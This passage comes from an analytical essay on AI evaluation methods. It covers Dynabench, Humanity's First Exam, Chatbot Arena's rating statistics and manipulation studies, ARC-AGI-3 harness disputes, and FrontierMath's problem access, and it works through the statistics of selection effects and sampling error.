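The strongest favourable result in *Dynabench* comes from hate speech detection. The analysts began with a RoBERTa model trained on 470,000 hateful or abusive statements and spent four rounds trying to trick it. From the second round on, they also made minimal edits to about half of their entries to change the correct label. The later models made fewer errors and did best on every round's data. The last one scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests by other researchers, and beat the models those researchers had tested, so the gain extended beyond the analysts' own entries. *Dynabench* doesn't report how well the model would have done with as many new examples collected ordinarily, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data.

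The ANLI researchers kept the amount of training data constant and found that replacing some of the ordinary data with ANLI data improved performance, especially when the training set was small.

Other studies were less encouraging. Bartolo and colleagues, whose work supplied Dynabench's first questions about passages, found that training only on adversarial questions made models worse at ordinary ones. Training on both kinds largely avoided the loss. Huang and colleagues made minimal edits to NLI training data, like those the hate-speech analysts made, and found that models trained on the edited data generalised no better than models trained on unedited data. According to Phang and colleagues, a 2021 study by Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial data helped models on other adversarial sets but hurt their performance on text from different sources.

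More rounds may improve results. Phang and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues in which models did better after training on data from many successive rounds. Shirali and colleagues cite the same study among those showing that adversarial collection doesn't necessarily improve performance or robustness. The two summaries are compatible if the benefit appears only after many rounds, but that would be some evidence against a general rule that progress ends after three rounds.

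On this evidence, adversarial questions helped when added to ordinary training data but worked poorly as a replacement for it. The models in these studies were tiny by current standards and were trained directly on the task, so any benefit for today's models could be much larger or smaller.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind returned to tests of this kind on November 24, 2026, with questions that most people can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes how the team began with elementary mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media. The team used these to list 23 narrow skills, such as basic arithmetic or following a strict formatting instruction, and wrote new questions for each. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour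 of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Every starting question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and it had to seem absurd for a leading model to fail it. At least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The finished exam has 136 starting questions, each with three variants, making 544 prompts across 20 of the skills.

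The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each one correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single answers and 92.4% of families correct. The top five models averaged 85.8% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

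It may seem strange that models do so well on questions chosen because models fail them. But one slip was enough to qualify a question, and the five models had 20 tries between them. If every model got a certain question wrong only 5% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Many questions could therefore enter the exam because of an occasional slip. The leading models in the results are also newer than the five DeepMind used to select questions.

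Astra's errors look less random. If its 2.2% of wrong answers were independent, it would have passed only $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a few families that it gets wrong repeatedly. A single average can't distinguish a model like this from one that makes rare mistakes everywhere, and the difference matters when deciding which tasks to give a model.

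Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. The 73% is high partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, but it still implies that models went wrong at least about twice as often on those prompts as on the rest.

Comparisons with people need care because the selection of questions favoured people as well as working against models. DeepMind kept a starting question only if at least three of four human raters got it right. Even so, the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' single-answer scores. A person with that accuracy and randomly scattered errors would get all 16 answers in a family right about 21% of the time. Human errors surely cluster too, but people would also struggle to be perfectly consistent.

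The exam is a fixed benchmark for now. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private and has published the other 112. To find new questions, it is running a public contest until December 15, 2026. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that contestants submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, for a share of $50,000 in merchandise, and that winning entries should help shape later versions. If developers then train their models on similar questions, the process will repeat the Dynabench loop, with the public writing the questions and several companies' models as the targets.

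### From one failure to a failure rate

A confirmed failure proves that a model can fail on that question. If a company says that its model always counts objects correctly, one picture of coffee mugs that the model miscounts refutes the claim, no matter how many other pictures the contestant tried first. *Dynabench* searches for such failures because its designers cared more about worst-case performance than average performance, especially for systems in critical uses.

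The same failure is almost no evidence of how common such mistakes are. In the example of models A and B, A scored 0% on the questions chosen against it and 80% on the full set. Dynabench's error rates help by including unsuccessful attempts, but they only measure how often the model fails when people are trying to fool it. A more skilled or better-paid writer would produce a higher error rate from the same model. People who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model face the same difficulty when they report how often they succeeded.

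Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors accumulate. The arithmetic is right, since a model with 97% accuracy per step and independent errors would complete 23 steps without a mistake slightly less than half the time. But those percentages come from questions that DeepMind selected because some model had failed them. An ordinary office task may consist mostly of steps that no current model gets wrong, or it may depend on reading one cluttered diagram.

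To estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, an evaluator has to draw questions at random from that use and check the answers. This is a slow way to find rare failures. If a model fails on one ordinary question in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 random questions for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Someone writing questions to make the model fail might find it in an afternoon with a good hunch, but wouldn't know whether it affects one ordinary question in 10,000 or one in 100.

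## Chatbot Arena: rankings from questions that users make up

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public votes on questions that its visitors make up. Its designers wanted questions closer to everyday use than those in a fixed benchmark. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report that the free website opened in April 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by the following January. It later changed its name to LMArena and then, in January 2026, to Arena. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that the site's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

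Visitors compare two anonymous answers to their prompt, then vote for one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Developers can't train on a leaked answer key because there is no key, and each visitor decides what counts as a good answer.

### From votes to ratings

The site turns votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

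$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Only the difference between the ratings matters. If A leads by 50 points, $10^{-50/400}$ is about 0.75, so A should win $1/1.75$, or about 57%, of the votes.

A lead that small takes a while to show. If the two models were equally good, A's share after $n$ votes would vary around 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a share of 57.15% to lie 1.96 standard errors above 50%, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, we need

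$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.0715}\right)^2 \approx 190.$$

Even with 190 votes, a model with a true 50-point lead would miss the threshold about half the time. Detecting the lead four times out of five would take about 380 votes. A model with a 10-point lead would win only 51.4% of votes, so it would need about 4,600 votes just to reach the threshold.

The site has too many models to compare every pair this way, so it uses a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, to find the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. If model A usually beats model B, and B usually beats model C, A gets a higher rating than C even if voters have never compared the two directly. A vote between B and C can therefore affect A's position.

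### Choosing the best of 27 variants

The best-known criticism of the site comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that companies could test unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names, then publish only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision.

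Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured rating differs from its true rating by chance, and a company that picks the highest is picking the luckiest. Suppose the errors follow a normal curve, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the chance that one variant scores less than $x$ standard errors above its true rating. The chance that all 27 do so is $\Phi(x)^{27}$. For the typical best score, this chance is one half:

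$$\Phi(x)^{27} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \Phi(x) \approx 0.975, \qquad x \approx 1.95.$$

The average best score is slightly higher, at about two standard errors, because a few extremely lucky scores pull it up.

This bonus shrinks as each variant gets more votes. Between evenly matched models, one rating point equals about 0.144 percentage points of the vote. A variant with 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 rating points, so the luckiest of 27 variants would gain about 22 rating points. With 3,000 votes each, the luckiest would gain about 13.

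Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers couldn't see the scores of other companies' private variants, so their audit doesn't show how much Meta gained.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. LMArena estimates that selection adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this benefit fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It argues that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one.

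LMArena's estimate of 11 points is believable, since the calculation above gives about 14 for the best of 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each. The critics' estimate is less useful because it comes from a simulation and depends on how different they assumed the variants to be. They also report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.

But the overlapping margins don't refute the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from random gaps like this one. New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck, but if the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones would only halve a lucky gain from the first 3,000. New votes also don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. A company that tries 27 styles of answer and keeps the one voters like most should keep its lead, because next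 month's voters will probably like the same things.

The site has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" label until enough people have voted on it after its release. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a company that lists a model before its general release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. But companies may still test as many private variants as the site can handle and learn the scores privately. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

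### Votes cast in bad faith

People can also vote dishonestly. The main protection is that voters don't know which models they're judging, but models have recognisable writing styles. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with help from the site's developers, estimates from simulations that roughly a thousand votes could change the order of the leading models if the site had no defences. To cast that many votes, an attacker would have to submit tens of thousands of prompts, because any given model seldom comes up.

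*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) lowers the figure to hundreds of votes in tests on 1.7 million past votes, by also exploiting contests between other models. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 past votes covering 55 models. Each kind could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and a combination by up to 45.

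The largest effects needed a lot of manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 dishonest votes, about a tenth of their data, though fewer than 2,000 were often enough to move a model up two or three places. On a site with millions of votes, the same shares would amount to far more votes. All three studies used recorded or simulated votes, and in early 2025 the site's developers knew of no real attempts at manipulation.

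The site's defences include bot detection and limits on how fast people can vote. In September 2025 the site also began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues tested an early filter of this kind on 25 normal users and 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless. It wrongly flagged one of the normal users and caught 13 of the others, who would be easier to spot than a careful manipulator.

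### Length, formatting and tone

Honest voters can also be swayed by things other than the quality of an answer. In August 2024 the site's developers wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reports that the ranking changed when the developers corrected for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists.

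The correction adds a term to the rating formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B + \gamma d)/400}}.$$

Here $d$ is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\gamma$ is the number of rating points that each extra unit of length adds. The site estimates $\gamma$ and the ratings together from the votes, and can add similar terms for formatting. Suppose A leads by 50 points, but its answers are usually longer, which accounts for 30 of those points. Its corrected lead is 20 points, so it should win about 53% of votes against answers of the same length.

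This correction works well if voters simply like long answers, but if the longer answers are also more thorough, it takes away credit that A deserved. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) raises the same problem with its own correction for emoji and emotional tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better. A cleaner test would show voters the same content written in different styles. Style also affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site went back to uncorrected ratings by default for its search leaderboard.

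*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring factual accuracy separately from other qualities improved evaluations by AI models but made no significant difference to those by ordinary people.

Things other than the answers' style can also bias voters. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into contests partway through. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The site now corrects for both biases.

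### Who votes, and on what

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same contests. The students didn't know which models had written the answers and spent three to five minutes on each contest checking facts online. Visitors agreed with individual students in 73% to 83% of contests. The students agreed with each other in 79% of contests for one pair of models and 90% for another.

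Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of contests, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%. These results correspond to a lead of about 250 rating points based on the visitors' votes and 330 to 370 based on the students'. Visitors picked the right winner but underestimated its lead, probably because they missed some factual errors. When two models are closely matched, missing such errors could determine which ranks higher.

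The choice of questions can matter even more. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts per topic, using an AI judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points, though both are rough because each topic had only 30 prompts. A model's overall rating therefore depends heavily on how many visitors are programmers.

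Chiang and colleagues expected most of their visitors to be hobbyists and researchers. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 prompts with dozens about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian could have risen in the rankings without improving. A retired model gets no new votes and can't benefit from such a shift. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had effectively stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

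One remedy is to publish separate rankings. In November 2025 the site added eight rankings for occupational fields, such as law and medicine, and an "Expert" ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. The votes in the Expert ranking still come from the users who typed those prompts, whether or not they are experts.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 frequent voters. The average rank correlation between these rankings and the overall one was 0.43 under one rating method and 0.04 under the other, which is almost no relationship. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to most people's preferences.

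That may be true, but noise could explain much of the result. These voters submitted an average of 59 different prompts across 20 models, or about six contests per model. With so few contests, each rating would have a standard error of roughly 140 points, so even people with identical tastes would produce very different rankings. The large gap between the two methods, which used the same votes, also suggests that the individual rankings are unstable. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree with each other more than with the crowd.

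Voters also change their standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The same individuals became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change, so asking people which answer was better gave steadier results than asking whether either was good enough.

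There is less evidence about other groups of voters. Scale AI started a rival ranking based on comparisons its own users make during their chats. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) ranks OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second, after correcting for length, formatting and loading time. Neither ranking can show how a panel recruited to match the general population would vote.

### Learning what voters like

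Developers can't memorise answers to fresh questions, but they can still learn what visitors tend to ask and which answers they prefer. Some questions also recur; Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near copies.

Some developers see far more of these prompts than others. A company that runs its own models receives every prompt the site sends to them, while one whose models run on another company's servers may have to request a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%. The two estimates are closer than they seem, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately,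 at 8.9%, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%. LMArena also says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

To test how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

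| Training data from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at answering the kind of question asked on the site without gaining academic knowledge. Practice on real users' prompts could make a model more useful to them, so this isn't necessarily gaming. But the higher win rate was not a sign of greater general ability, at least as far as MMLU can measure it.

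LMArena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. ArenaHard results usually match the live rankings closely, but they might not for a model trained on this kind of data, so the gain with real voters might be smaller or larger.

Meta optimised a version of Llama 4 for the voters. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see what voters had chosen between, and added the version that Meta had released to the public.

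## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games with no human judge

On Chatbot Arena, people both write the questions and judge the answers, so it's hard to tell how much each role contributes to the site's problems. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, like an improvised test, but has no human judge. A system plays small games it hasn't seen before, and a program counts its moves and calculates the score.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions at each step. Nobody tells it what the shapes represent or how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player might press a direction, see which square moves, run into a guard, and only then realise that some squares are dangerous.

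The two earlier benchmarks in the series, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), use static puzzles rather than games. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the series, built each puzzle from a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

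Besides its 25 public games, ARC-AGI-3 has two hidden sets of 55 games each. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests leading models on one set, which it calls "semi-private" because it has to send the games to the companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep the data, but the foundation accepts that some may leak over time. The other set is used for the competition, where entrants hand over their code and never see the games.

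### How a program scores a game

Before the launch, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished. If that baseline is $h$ actions and a system needs $a$, where $a$ is at least $h$, the system's score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Trying every possible move therefore scores close to zero, even if it eventually completes the level. A total of 100% means the system finished every level at least as efficiently as the baseline.

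The Decoder reported at the launch that people solved all 135 games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. About half of those who finish a level take more actions than the median, which lowers their score, and people who give up score nothing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

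### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 opened on March 25, 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the next models of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The table shows results on the semi-private games from July onwards. The dates and most of the adapted scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

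| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% | 100% |

In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had given a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Whichever figure is right, Claude leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one, but neither lead is very secure. ARC Prize runs each model once, and if most games ended near zero or full marks, the standard error of the 11-point gap on the standard setup would be about 8 points. On the adapted setup, both models are too close to the maximum for the difference to mean much.

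*Results* lists one score per model without naming the setup, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 99.9% in eight weeks. On the same setup, they went from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a remarkable improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% score. (A "harness" is the software in a test setup.) ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the foundation isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

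### What the adapted setup supplied

OpenAI looked into the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup in July because its models' scores seemed too low. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but it could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI found two causes. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

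OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. The adapted setup that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra in September had the same two changes. It gave Astra no information about the games and no tools for running code.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

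| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Surprisingly, the adapted setup raised the score in the bottom row by more than 60 points, even though that model does no private reasoning and so had none to preserve. If "none" means what it seems to mean, most of that gain must have come from keeping a better record of the game. The adapted setup also cost less, at about $19,000 for Astra's best run compared with $26,000 for its best standard run. The $19,000 works out to roughly $340 a game over 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

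OpenAI argues that the adapted score should count because its models are trained to work this way and do so in its products. People also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a setup that erases a model's thoughts puts it at a disadvantage that no human tester had.

ARC Prize defends the standard score because it gives every model the same simple interface, which makes different companies' results comparable. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions by choosing for itself what to write down. In addition, the foundation can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's software carries from one move to the next. The Decoder reported in July that the foundation defended its standard approach as fair, and that the two sides disagreed about whether it had used an outdated OpenAI interface.

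OpenAI has the better argument if the question is what its models can do. Keeping a model's own notes and thoughts is elicitation, since the model still has to discover every rule by itself. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies, but giving every model the same interface isn't necessarily neutral. The interface favours models that write good notes to themselves, and may disadvantage models trained to rely on private reasoning. Since September, ARC Prize has committed to publishing both scores with labels.

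Other developers' setups do much more. Zeng and colleagues built a system in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan moves. They reported 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

These results are weaker evidence than ARC Prize's. Zeng and colleagues used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the total slightly even when the second model is no stronger. NVIDIA scored 100% on the public games but 30% on the semi-private ones. Anyone can study the public games while designing the software, and The Decoder described an early hand-built setup that scored 97.1% on a game its makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize reports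 that a competition entrant also found results on the public games to be a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

### General ability or practice on similar games

Simple memorisation can't explain the rise, because the high scores in the tables come from games that ARC Prize never published. The companies' servers have processed all 55 games, so some leakage is possible, but it would have to be extensive to raise a model's score to 100%.

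Practice on similar games is much harder to rule out. ARC Prize thinks developers probably trained on imitations of the two earlier benchmarks' puzzles, and they could do the same with small games. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, The Decoder named targeted training data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as plausible causes of the jump, noting that Anthropic hadn't explained it. No company in the table has published enough about its training to show whether it used similar games.

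The competitions show how much specialised work can raise scores. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model that small has very little general ability, so most of its score must come from practice on this kind of puzzle. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% on hidden games, using an open-source system that runs offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though the games were different and the team used its own software. Teams across the two competitions averaged nearly 12 submissions each, so the winners could keep whatever happened to score well.

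Models that do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't always do well on ARC-AGI-3's games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (81.7% and 83.9%), but on ARC-AGI-3 Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet scored 72.44%. Playing games may require a separate ability that only some models have, or Anthropic may have trained Sonnet for it. Some of the gap could also come from the setups used to test the models, which *Results* doesn't identify.

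ARC Prize has one check for overfitting, which compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private games. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, so a model should do worse on them. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games, scoring 13.3% against 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This could suggest exposure to the public games, but each of the 25 games is worth 4 points, so luck could easily explain the difference. ARC Prize tolerates a difference of up to 15 points when it verifies outside submissions. The check also stops working at high scores, because a model that has learned the style of the games and a model that can learn any game would both score close to 100% on both sets.

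How the models played is better evidence of general ability. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and its notes record objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up during play. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on efficiency even after machines could finish the games. Such efficient play looks more like working out rules than trying things at random, but a model with a lot of practice on grid games would also work out their rules quickly.

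The models' results outside the benchmark support the same conclusion. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended, when its official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%. So part of the later rise came from removing an obstacle in the test, and the models were already better at unfamiliar games than their early scores implied. That doesn't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, because both scores came from the same setup. The published evidence fits a mixture of greater ability and practice but doesn't show how much each contributed.

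### Asking a judge program

*Interactive Benchmarks*, the 2026 paper that attributed contamination to fixed inputs, proposes another interactive test without a human judge. A model has to find an answer by asking a judge program a limited number of questions. The paper found that the models of the time still had plenty of room to improve.

Limiting the number of questions rewards models that ask good ones. With $k$ yes-or-no questions, a model can tell apart at most $2^k$ possibilities, so 20 questions are enough for about a million, but only if each one rules out half of what remains. A model that guesses single answers rules out one possibility at a time. ARC-AGI-3 puts similar pressure on players by lowering their score for every action beyond the baseline.

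Replies in ARC-AGI-3 are more reliable because they come from a game engine, which can't be wrong about its own rules. A judge program that accepts questions in ordinary language has to interpret them, and a misinterpretation can mislead a good model. But such questions let a model investigate in ways the designers didn't foresee, while an ARC-AGI-3 player can only choose from a list of legal actions.

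ARC-AGI-3 has no human judge, so its scores avoid the taste and inattention that affect votes on Chatbot Arena, and ARC Prize publishes replays so outsiders can check how a model played. But as with the Winograd schemas, nobody could adapt the test to what a system had already mastered, for example by adding a game with an opponent or one whose rules change halfway through. The games are all deterministic and have fixed goals, and the test's replacement, ARC-AGI-4, isn't due until early 2027.

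## Mathematicians as examiners: from FrontierMath to unpublished research problems

Mathematics suits tests written by experts because a new question can take a specialist weeks to answer, and whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on who marks it. A program can also check the results of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but those games have to be simple enough for untrained people. Mathematicians have tested AI systems with secret problems with numerical answers, research problems they had solved but not published, and unsolved problems.

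### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI and paid mathematicians to submit new problems with solutions. More than 70 contributed, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). The first three tiers have about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. A fourth tier has 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects.

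Every FrontierMath answer is an integer or a symbolic expression, so a program can mark it. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a contributor to the fourth tier recalls that the answer had to be a single exact number of at least 20 digits. A system has no realistic chance of guessing such a number, but it could correctly guess whether a conjecture is true about half the time.

The drawback of these benchmarks is that nobody marks the reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how far they test mathematical reasoning, since a model might reach the right number by a shortcut. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out that automatic marking also makes the problems suitable for reinforcement learning, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar ones.

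In mid-May 2025, Epoch AI brought about 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to write problems. They signed non-disclosure agreements and tried their problems on OpenAI's o4-mini. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* compares the experience to working with "a very, very good graduate student". As with Dynabench's questions, a set built from problems that one model failed would be biased against that model.

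When FrontierMath launched, the best systems solved 2% of the problems, and the organisers didn't expect scores above 5% for years. By September 2025 GPT-5 had reached 24.83%. In May 2026 *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a system built to assist mathematicians had solved 23 of 48 problems in the fourth tier, some of which Epoch AI had thought AI might not solve for decades. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reported in a review of AI forecasts that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

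These scores aren't fully comparable, because Epoch AI added harder problems and the test setups varied. The co-mathematician, for example, could call its models an unlimited number of times, unlike most systems tested before it. But differences in setup are unlikely to account for a rise from 2% to 94%.

### Who could see the problems

The FrontierMath problems were kept off the internet, but OpenAI could see nearly all of them and their solutions. Outsiders learned this, and that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, when the company reported a high score for its o3 model. Epoch AI had kept back only 50 problems for independent testing. The two organisations replied that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems, and that the held-out problems were there for unbiased tests.

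Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could still have used the problems to pick the best-scoring version of a model, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. The held-out set helps, but it has only 50 problems. If a model solves a quarter of them, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so an advantage of 5 or even 10 points on the other problems could easily go unnoticed.

To test the co-mathematician, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test. This protects the problems better than a promise does, though the company running the model still receives them, as with ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games.

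### First Proof

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research for First Proof, a project to test whether AI systems could do research-level mathematics without an expert's help. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less but had never posted or presented any of them. Anyone could take part. The mathematicians put encrypted answers online and released the key on February 13, about a week after the questions.

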